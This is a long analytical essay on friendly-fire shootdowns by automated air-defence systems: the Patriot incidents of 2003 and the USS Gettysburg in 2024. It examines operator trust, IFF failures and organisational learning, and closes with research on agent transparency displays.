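An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little else flies that high, and people will accept a great deal of risk in a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode, and Hawley's early studies supported that. He thought the software was too "brittle", meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

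The Army changed its practice during the Gulf War of 1991. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to approve each step, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. The Army was delighted with Patriot. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew had shot one down, and he thinks the success made the Army complacent about the automatic mode.

Even Patriot's success in the Gulf War was disputed. *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (1999) reports an "absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores for its engagements and the scores based on video recordings. The article takes a side, defending the video evidence against its critics. But its complaint that the Army should have used the recordings in its own studies is hard to dismiss, given how much trust the Army later based on its own scores.

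### A Tornado coming home

By 2003, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft in that year's Iraq war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. But crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an RAF board of inquiry's findings on the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2.48 am local time, it had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. A nearby Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply, so they fired.

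The software had compared the track with a stored description of an anti-radiation missile, which covered the flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, the software analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, among other things. The criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A jet descending towards the battery with a silent transponder fitted them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

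The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. To predict the system, an operator needs to know that an anti-radiation missile label can be provisional and that a few more seconds of tracking may remove it. But waiting is hard for people who think a missile is heading for their own radar, and the crew's training had taught them to recognise generic threats, not false alarms.

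It is unclear how long they could have waited. The Ministry of Defence gives them about one minute to decide, which is enough for a radio call if someone is available to answer. Hawley, in a 2007 paper, gives less than ten seconds, and The Cove gives three minutes between the aircraft's classification and its destruction. The three figures may measure different intervals. The British figure deserves the most weight because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his in passing in a discussion of ballistic missiles.

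This crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for IFF Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq, though their equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted mode, was working.

The Tornado's IFF was not working. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered a single query during the whole mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not trigger the cockpit warning. The airmen had good reason to think their aircraft was identifying itself, so they did not know they needed to follow the procedures for flying home without IFF. The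 soldiers on the ground took the lack of a reply as one more sign that the aircraft was a missile.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had crews put the launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second check before a battery fired. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not engage anything until someone returned a launcher to ready.

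Eleven days later, in Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference caused a battery's radar to track a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted the batteries to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley says the director either did not know this would happen or forgot in the rush.

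The interceptor was a PAC-3, the newest type of Patriot missile, which switches on its own seeker as it gets close and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker instead found the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

The second look had itself created the hazard. With launchers on standby, an order that sounded like preparation had become an order to fire, and nobody had renamed it. The tactical director needed to keep track of both the mode of the batteries and the status of the launchers and work out their combined effect, because either one alone would have misled him.

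The official account is less detailed and slightly different. It took more than 20 months to appear because General John Abizaid of US Central Command had asked for a review of the findings, according to press coverage reproduced in the AI Incident Database. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators found two batteries had misidentified the Hornet as an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The investigators' public summary did not explain the misidentification or describe the violations. Misidentifying an aircraft is different from detecting a false track that corresponds to no real object. If Hawley is right about the interference, the crew could not have learned anything about the Hornet from the track, however long they studied it. Yet his own 2007 paper describes the aircraft as misclassified, which may just be shorthand.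 The Defense Science Board found that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, and the board does seem to have expected a lot of someone who thought he had only prepared to fire.

### How often would an alarm be right?

In both cases a crew, or their headquarters, had to decide how far to trust a label. Part of the answer depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft were flying. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged.

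Suppose the software wrongly classed one sortie in 1,000 as a missile. The rate is invented, to keep the arithmetic easy. It would give 41 false alarms over the month. If all nine real missiles also set off an alarm, the share of alarms that were right would be

9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 0.18, or 18 per cent.

This software correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of friendly flights, yet about four in five of its alarms are false because there are so many friendly flights. These rates are invented, and different ones would give a very different share of false alarms.

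| Friendly sorties wrongly classed as missiles | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | fewer than 1 | 96% |

The number of real attacks matters just as much. With 900 enemy missiles instead of nine, and the same error rate of one in 1,000, 96 per cent of alarms would be correct. A crew would then be sensible to trust every label. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

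The calculation is much simplified. It counts each sortie once, although about 60 Patriot batteries might each have observed the same aircraft many times. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations in the millions. With 4.1 million observations, 41 false alarms would mean one mistake in every 100,000, which sounds very low. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, though they surely cluster around aircraft with broken IFF that are descending towards a radar. Finally, it counts only the missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, so any heading elsewhere would add to the true alarms.

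It also combines two kinds of alarm. All nine real attacks were by ballistic missiles, but Patriot labeled the Tornado an "anti-radiation missile". Hawley counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so the only known shot at an "anti-radiation missile" hit a Tornado. One case is too few to establish an error rate, but it gives operators little reason to trust that label.

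By coincidence, 18 per cent is also Hawley's figure for the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft, two out of eleven. The invented rate is the share of alarms that were right. The other nine engagements, or 82 per cent, were correct, but this does not contradict the invented rate, because Hawley's figure leaves out any false alarms at which crews held their fire.

Firing can be reasonable even when an alarm is probably false. Commanders feared chemical warheads, and a missile that gets through might kill far more people than a mistaken shot at an aircraft. But a crew that knows most alarms are false will use the remaining seconds to check, whereas the Patriot crews had learned to trust the system.

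### Why the crews believed it

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reviews the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it, and traces the crews' trust to decisions that other people had made years before. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers kept looking for technical cures, such as more artificial intelligence, without fully fixing the faults. The test findings did not reach the training courses or operating procedures, so users went on believing that the system could not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

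Testers didn't worry about the software's mistakes because they assumed operators would compensate for them, but they never tested whether operators could. Hawley calls this sort of design "undisciplined automation," in which engineers automate what they can and leave the remaining tasks to people, without first working out what those tasks are or whether anyone can do them.

The Army then taught the crews not to compensate. Hawley describes an organisational culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The RAF board described the training in nearly the same words, but it had shared information with the American investigators, so the two accounts may not be independent. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills". Crews practised engagements as a fixed routine, much as they practised setting up the equipment, and their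 superiors judged them ready for combat if they did it smoothly. Hawley remarks that drilled crews become brittle in the same sense as the software, in that they do well until something happens that the drill did not cover.

The Army made matters worse by putting inexperienced people in key positions in the battery's van and at battalion headquarters. After 1991 it had reduced its crews' experience and training, on the common belief that a more automatic system needs operators with less skill. Hawley thinks it needs operators with more skill, because someone who steps in only when the software is wrong has to understand how it reaches its answers, even in the strangest cases, which are also the hardest to train for.

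General Vane asked Hawley's team how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that nobody can reliably do this. Watching a system that nearly always works is mentally tiring, and people cannot keep it up for long when nothing happens. They are also slow to notice trouble in a process they are not running themselves, and slower still to take it over, because they first have to work out what is going on. Engineers call this job supervisory control, in which the machine does the work and a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes. Hawley came to think it unreasonable to expect people to do this reliably with a complex automated system. The US military requires "positive human control" over such weapons, but in his experience officials treated the requirement as met if somebody was sitting at the controls.

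Poor vigilance seems a weak explanation for the Tornado shootdown, though. The crew noticed the symbol, queried the track and fired promptly, but they had no reason to doubt what they saw. The misplaced trust in Hawley's diagnosis fits the case much better than the boredom does. His two remedies are also in some tension. If people are bound to be bad at monitoring, better training can only help so much, and Hawley admits that he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would look like. Perhaps that is why he also wanted to change how much the system did by itself.

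Hawley's account is a reconstruction from documents, interviews and observation, and he has a stake in the answer. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning the Army against relying on automatic mode, and he reports with some satisfaction that an investigator later told him it had predicted everything. But he also criticises his own profession. He reviewed two decades of assessments and found that human-factors specialists had studied Patriot's controls and symbols and handed out questionnaires, but missed that the operators' job had changed completely. None of the documents mentioned the Vincennes. The Defense Science Board's panel, which finished its work in June 2004, some months before Hawley briefed General Vane, also criticised the automatic way of working and the training to trust it.

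### Broken IFF, or something wider

On 14 May 2004 the US and British governments publicly explained the Tornado shootdown differently. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. The British minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its rules for self-defence, and that no single cause was to blame.

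The Tornado's IFF was one of eight contributory factors listed by the RAF board. The others were the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the routing of aircraft, and the orders and instructions. The planners of the route home, for instance, had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or how far they could shoot. The board did not rank the factors, but it stated that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, and it made no equally firm claim about anything else. It also faulted the battery for lacking Mode 1 codes, although if the Tornado's IFF had lost all power, it would presumably not have answered in Mode 1 either.

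The Defense Science Board listed three shortfalls, starting with IFF. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel could not understand why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The second shortfall was the lack of a shared air picture. People tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft shared tracks and identified each one the same way, but the links and the methods for matching tracks did not exist, and a battery could be "very much alone". The third was Patriot's own operating philosophy, displays and software.

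IFF failure partly explains the Tornado shootdown. But if Mode 4 was known to fail often, silent aircraft were common, and a system that counted silence as evidence of a missile was bound to mislabel a friendly aircraft eventually. The evidence for bad IFF therefore supports Hawley's point about known faults. IFF explains the Hornet even less well, since a track produced by interference has no transponder to reply. Early on, the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* called broken transponders an unlikely explanation for three separate cases. In the third, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

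The Patriot crew's isolation is a more plausible alternative to Hawley's account. The RAF board thought that a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. But the order that led to the loss of the Hornet came from a battalion headquarters, where the tactical director was not isolated but misunderstood what his order would do.

### What changed afterwards

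The British repairs were single-loop, though neither the inquiries nor Hawley use the term. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to respond to every kind of IFF failure. Both measures make IFF more reliable, but everyone still depends on it. The Army's software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, was also mostly single-loop, because it corrected faults that had shown up in Iraq.

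Putting launchers on standby is harder to classify as single-loop or double-loop learning. The commanders had stopped trusting the automatic mode, and that change of assumption is double-loop. But their repair was single-loop, because they changed only a launcher setting and left the mode, the orders and the training as they were. The gap between their doubt and their repair contributed to Lieutenant White's death.

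The Army later replaced this practice with a proper control. *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article by Hawley in Armed Forces Journal, describes Weapon Safe, a feature that requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. This is double-loop learning, at least in units that use the feature, because they no longer assume that a veto is enough protection.

After the Hornet was shot down, the Air Force made the most drastic change by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved the shot. This was also double-loop learning, because it dropped the old rules' assumption that an isolated crew could judge when it was under attack. It was not clearly an improvement, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley thinks the rule in effect took Patriot out of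 the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed stopping. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots in 2017.

The Army also tested a battalion-level fire coordination centre, which might take over the decision to shoot. This was again double-loop learning, because the Army was conceding that two people in a van were no longer enough. The model was the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, where the crew of the Vincennes had convinced one another that an airliner was an F-14. More people with more information can correct a mistake or spread it, and Hawley wrote that the centre still had to be shown to improve decisions in the few seconds available.

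The Army reformed its training only in part. Courses came to include incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to question the system's labels. The old assumption that the system was always right gave way to an acceptance that it is not, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. But most of the new lessons were added to old courses, which did not get much longer. The Army still believed it could produce a competent crew in roughly the same time as before, and Hawley describes no comparable reform of how it certifies a crew as ready. He had complained that certification measured little more than the ability to perform the drills.

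### Whether the changes lasted

The first real check was the field test of the new software in 2006. Hawley's team watched the soldiers prepare and saw them complete the training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, mistaken shots at friendly aircraft were still far too common, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks. Hawley points out that a test with badly prepared soldiers cannot separate faults in the equipment from faults in the training. For the same reason, his own evidence shows that crews and software together still made the old mistakes, but not how much the software had improved.

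The request to release the software nonetheless reported that all was well and mostly ignored the human problems. Hawley found an administrative reason why such problems persist. If a test exposes a fault in equipment, the programme manager must produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator tracks progress, but if the fault is in training or procedures, the evaluator can only inform the commands responsible, which need not reply.

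Something similar happened when Hawley's team and the air defence school tried out a new kind of course, with expert instructors and deliberate practice on hard cases. The trial went well, and units got permission to buy the training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team thought mattered most.

After the 2006 test, the Army's evaluators concluded that the updated Patriot demanded more of its operators than the current training standard provided. In his 2011 article, Hawley quotes the Pentagon's director of operational testing as concluding the same from what was then the latest test. In 2017 Hawley was still reporting incidents like those of 2003 in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. He acknowledged that the Army had partly corrected its training. But it takes several years of full-time work to become even competent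 at managing an air battle, and the Army's personnel system kept moving people to other jobs before they reached that level.

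## USS Gettysburg, 2024: not knowing which functions had failed

Just before midnight Greenwich time on 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets coming in to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet moments after its two airmen ejected. The second passed a plane's length or two behind the other jet. The ship's crew had mistaken both jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there for more than a year.

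When the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado in 2003, the broken IFF was on the aircraft and nobody knew about it. Sailors on the Gettysburg had been recording repeated failures in the ship's own equipment for at least a week, but the people on watch when the ship fired thought the equipment was working.

Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's investigation and, according to a detailed account in Air Force Times, found the accident entirely avoidable. The Navy released the 152-page report in December 2025 with many passages blacked out.

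### Three ways to recognise a friendly jet

The Gettysburg had three electronic aids that could have shown her crew that the tracks were friendly. One was IFF Mode 5, an encrypted query that only friendly equipment can answer. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship sends this query automatically before any missile launch, and that a valid reply blocks the shot. If no reply comes, the track could still be friendly.

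Link 16 is a data link on which each aircraft broadcasts its identity and position in a message called a PPLI (precise participant location and identification). The ship doesn't have to query the aircraft, but if the messages stop arriving, the friendly symbol may disappear from the crew's screens.

The third aid, cooperative engagement, pools the radar measurements of several ships and aircraft into common tracks. It helps most when a ship's own radar loses a contact, because the other radars can maintain the track, along with the identity already assigned to it.

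All three were unreliable. The table combines findings from the investigation, as reported by Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, with details from *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the redacted report. Shukla misdates the report's release by eight months, so his counts of IFF failures deserve a little caution.

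| Aid | Faults before the shootdown |
|---|---|
| IFF Mode 5 | About eleven failures a day in the preceding week, and five failures and resets in the last five hours. The display showed old replies or no Mode 5 replies, and the system failed to match IFF data to the pooled tracks. |
| Link 16 | Poor performance for weeks, with frequent short losses. On the night itself, an outage from about 18:15 until just after 21:00. |
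| Cooperative engagement | Known problems when the ship deployed. Eyer says it was not working at all on the night. |

The three aids that could have caught a mistake may all have depended on the same software. Eyer writes that one piece of Aegis software, Command and Decision, was holding up Mode 5 replies, PPLI messages and electronic-warfare reports. By his account, a sailor recognised one of the jets from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the system. He adds that the Navy had delivered the software with these faults and had not told the ship.

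Eyer wrote in early 2025, months before the Navy released its findings, and relied on informants he doesn't name. Later statements support part of his account. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. Business Insider reported that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system, affecting identification, tracking and weapons coordination. Neither statement confirms that the same fault blocked all three kinds of message.

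### How the jets became "unknown"

The Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the Truman's strike group (the carrier and her escorts), but had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. A strike group official told investigators there had been no time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

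The shootdown happened on the night of the group's first strike on Houthi positions. The Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning the strike. Shukla reports that they had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand over targets. The Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected, and the carrier reassigned some of the returning strike jets to air defense. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors about it.

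The strike aircraft had landed by about 22:00. Some patrolling fighters, their tankers and an E-2D Hawkeye radar plane were still in the air, but people aboard the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft was back on deck.

As the last fighters were returning, the watch in the Gettysburg's combat information centre was changing and the IFF was malfunctioning again. The ship's helicopter was also landing, and a cruiser has to switch off part of its main radar to avoid harming a nearby helicopter. The Hawkeye might have covered the gap, but its radar was faulty too. Eyer says that at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar lost it. When the radar picked the jet up again, somebody labelled it an incoming missile. If this account is right, the crew lost the jet's identity along with the old track, as the imaginary battery did with the returning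 transport.

In Shukla's chronology, the crew detected two incoming tracks at 23:23. The first jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier for landing. The second was five nautical miles behind. A minute later the Gettysburg's crew announced by radio that they were engaging the first track, and fired in what Hodges took to be self-defence. They fired at the second track about 40 seconds later. (Air Force Times puts the shots at 23:25 and 23:26.) The airmen in the first jet watched the launch and assumed the missile was aimed at a drone they had been looking for themselves.

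### Who knew, and where the knowledge stopped

Several of the ship's watchstanders told investigators that the IFF often failed, and the watch officer's logbook recorded the failures. The strike group did not receive this information in a usable form, and the sailors who took over the watch did not receive it.

Shukla says that the strike group was unaware of the evening's five IFF failures and resets, and that nobody reported them up the chain of command even though standing orders required every American ship in the group to have a fully working IFF. Air Force Times differs slightly, reporting that the strike group had left the failures essentially unaddressed. Both accounts may be right if commanders had known for weeks that the Gettysburg's systems were in poor shape but not that its IFF had failed five times that evening.

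The Navy's definition of a reportable fault may have made it easier for the crew not to report the IFF failures. The manual that Shukla quotes counts a malfunction as a "casualty" if it affects the ship's main task and the crew cannot correct it within 48 hours. An IFF that works again after a reset would not qualify, so the crew may have thought each failure too small to report, though this is a guess. The definition suits equipment that stays broken better than equipment that fails intermittently. Intermittent failures can be more dangerous, because everyone in the room knows not to rely on an IFF that is plainly not working.

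In *Status of the Force*, a speech to a naval conference, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commands the Navy's surface ships, praised a crew with better habits. Sailors on the destroyer USS Curtis Wilbur regularly briefed the ship's leaders in person about troublesome equipment, and the ship sailed with only two open casualty reports. That number is reassuring because the crew reported problems freely. On the Gettysburg, five unreported resets would not have changed the number of open reports.

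The Washington Times (2025) reported that the operators who took over at the change of watch did not know about the IFF malfunction and saw the returning jets as unknown contacts. Investigators blamed distractions and an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The belief was understandable because Link 16 had come back two hours earlier, the IFF had recovered from each reset, and a track with no reply looks the same whether or not the equipment is working.

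How much a missing reply tells the crew depends heavily on the state of the equipment. Suppose that a track coming towards the ship is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and that a missile never replies. If the IFF is healthy and misses one friendly jet in 100, the chance that a silent track is friendly is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.01, or 1 per cent.

If the IFF is failing and misses every second friendly jet, the chance is

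0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.33, or 33 per cent.

The rates are invented, but they show how the new watch could read the screen correctly and still be badly wrong about what it meant. The operators were assuming conditions like those in the first calculation, while the ship's actual conditions resembled those in the second.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reported that investigators found the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That sounds like an unusual form of automation bias. The system failed to identify the jets as friendly, but the operators themselves inferred that they were missiles, because they had faced real missiles and drones that night and believed all their own aircraft had landed.

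### Five minutes without an order

The staff aboard the Truman could have stopped the Gettysburg. The strike group used "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts on his own judgement unless a superior forbids it. The superior's veto has the same weakness as a veto over a machine.

At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the Gettysburg had reported a missile. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible mistake spread, and the Navy has a code word for this situation, "Bittersweet". But the battle watch captain, the officer who monitors the battle for the admiral, did not cancel the engagement or order anyone to cease fire for almost five minutes.

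There seem to have been several reasons. TWZ reports confusion about what the Gettysburg was firing at, and says calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. Eyer writes that a woman on the carrier announced on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough to get through the noise. Investigators found a lack of "forceful backup", which means challenging a colleague's mistake until somebody acts.

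Shukla points to how the group divided its work. A commander on the Truman controlled the fighters while the Gettysburg controlled the missiles, so the people who best knew where the jets were did not directly control the weapons. The false belief about the equipment may also have contributed, since an officer on the carrier who assumed that IFF was working on the cruiser would have had some reason to think its crew could see a threat that he couldn't.

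According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have prevented the second shot. If Shukla's interval is right, the admiral had only about 40 seconds after the first launch to find out that something was wrong and intervene. Most of the five minutes came too late to help the second jet, but they could have mattered a great deal for a third aircraft, which the Gettysburg targeted but did not fire on.

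### The public summary and the equipment

The Navy published its findings on 4 December 2025. The short accompanying summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributed the shootdown to a lack of joint training, of forceful backup on the cruiser and of cohesion across the group, and did not mention the equipment. The Aviationist even states that no mechanical failures contributed, but lists the IFF malfunction a few paragraphs later. The two statements are consistent only if a software fault doesn't count as mechanical.

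Officials were more forthcoming when they briefed reporters that day, saying the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. That sum covers faults found across a force that had sent more than 30 warships into the Red Sea fighting, so it is weak evidence of how much the IFF fault alone contributed to the shootdown. But it is hard to reconcile with a summary in which nothing was wrong with the machines.

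The Navy had reason to stress the human causes. Investigators found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and noted that he had little awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. A crew that had known the return plan, or had asked the carrier about the two tracks, could have managed without IFF.

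However, the investigators considered the two kinds of cause together. In condemning the captain's decision, they cited the condition of the IFF, cooperative engagement and Link 16 systems and the watchstanders' poor proficiency, and found that he could have understood and mitigated both. On that reading, one of his mistakes was to act as if the equipment were sound when he could have known it was not. The summary omits this connection, so a reader would conclude that the ship lacked only better teamwork.

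Eyer was only partly right in predicting that the Navy would blame the captain and leave the wider problems alone. The investigators blamed Hodges most, but Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off the report as fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. He thought a proper assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude".

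### What the Navy changed, and what it blacked out

A few weeks after the shootdown, Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, promised to learn from it and apply the lessons (Breaking Defense, 2025). Besides the Aegis repairs, officials have since described 15 initiatives in the Navy's combat training and a new Office of Warfighting Advantage, which is supposed to bring the lessons of mishaps into future courses. McLane says that the Navy and its contractors now study Red Sea missile shots the way football coaches study game film, and send what they learn directly to the fleet. This should help with missile shots, but it would not by itself reveal an IFF system that fails eleven times a day on a ship that isn't firing.

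Correcting the software is single-loop learning, though the Navy does not use that term. It makes identification equipment fail less often, but crews can still assume that the equipment works unless somebody reports otherwise. The Navy would drop that assumption if, for instance, it required every new watch to check IFF and Link 16 against a known friendly aircraft before trusting a missing reply, or if it limited a ship's freedom to fire whenever those systems were failing. Shukla recommends tighter control of the second kind. He also mentions that the Navy adopted more restrictive air-defence procedures after the shootdown, but does not say what they require.

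The Navy redacted this investigation more heavily than the other three it released that day. The blacked-out parts include many of the conclusions, the names of those responsible and any punishments. Readers of the public version therefore cannot tell whether the Navy changed how crews report intermittent faults, what they hand over at a change of watch, or how the screens warn them of a failing IFF. The fleet may know more, because Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units so that they could change their own practices.

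The secrecy about punishments matters for learning too. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a senior official told reporters that the measures ranged from making sailors requalify for their watch to procedures under military law, and that he felt no obligation to publish them. Even the reason for Hodges's departure in January 2025 is unclear, since Air Force Times says that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times describes the end of a normal two-year tour. If Argyris was right about fear, it matters whether the Navy punished people for failing to report the faults or for admitting afterwards that they had known about them, because the second would give the next crew a reason to keep quiet.

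The airmen also had trouble finding out what was changing. Accounts they had shared with squadron mates appeared on social media during 2025, before the Navy published anything. Investigators who looked into why found that the airmen were upset because nobody seemed to be doing anything to prevent a similar incident.

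## Experiments on what operators should be shown

The sailors who took over the watch on USS Gettysburg would probably have read their screens differently if the display had shown how often the IFF had failed that evening. One such warning is easy to add, but a weapon system could report hundreds of facts about itself, and its operator may have ten seconds to read them, so someone has to choose which ones to show. The Navy's TADMUS programme, its response to the Vincennes shootdown, started from how officers make decisions, while Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory asked what a person would have to know about the machine to decide whether to step in.

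### What, why and what next

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents a three-level model of what a display can show about an "agent", meaning a robot or software that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Level 1 is what the agent is doing and plans to do. Level 2 is why it is doing that, including the constraints it must work within. Level 3 is what it predicts will happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain those forecasts are. Chen and colleagues adapted the model from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person notices things, understands what they mean together, and then anticipates what comes next.

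Suppose the IFF equipment on the imaginary airfield battery has failed and the software has just labelled an aircraft, track 14, as hostile. A screen with all three levels might look like this.

| Level | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| 1: what the system is doing | Automatic mode. Track 14 hostile. Launch in 8 seconds. |
| 2: why | No IFF reply, and on course for the runway. IFF equipment has failed. |
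| 3: what it expects, and how sure it is | With the IFF down, 80 labels in 100 are right. After a cancellation, a launch is still possible for 68 seconds. |

With level 1 alone, the operator can predict the launch but has no reason to stop it. The level 2 line adds a reason, which is the IFF failure. Level 3 shows that cancelling would carry little risk, because one label in five is wrong under these conditions and the battery would still have more than a minute to launch if the aircraft turned out to be hostile.

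Unlike Endsley's stages, the three levels do not build on one another, and Chen and colleagues think an operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3. That would work on the battery as long as the software's estimate accounted for the IFF failure. If the screen still showed 99 in 100, the figure for working equipment, an operator who had skipped the reasons could not tell that it was wrong.

Every added line also takes time to read. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information. They suggested that software could offset some of the increase by forecasting for the operator, and that designers could combine the results into simple graphics.

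### Four responses to a recommendation

Whether a display works depends on how operators respond to the machine's correct and incorrect recommendations. Chen and colleagues use the following terms from earlier research on automation.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Proper use | Disuse |
| **System is wrong** | Misuse | Proper disuse |

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado accepted a wrong label, which is misuse. A fifth possibility is that the operator rejects a bad recommendation and replaces it with another mistake. A good display should make both proper use and proper disuse more common. Chen and colleagues stress that it need not make people trust the system more, and that showing more of an unreliable system should make them trust it less. Some experimenters still report higher trust as if it were a benefit in itself.

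A single accuracy figure can hide a lot of misuse. If an agent's recommendations are right seven times in ten, an operator who accepts all of them makes the right decision 70 per cent of the time but rejects none of the bad recommendations. Experimenters therefore need to count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

### Base defence, a squad robot and a convoy

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues asked participants to command a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer. For every mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Each participant worked with three levels of agent transparency. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by Chen and colleagues, reports that participants performed better and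 trusted the agent more as transparency increased, and that the added information did not lengthen their decision time or increase their workload.

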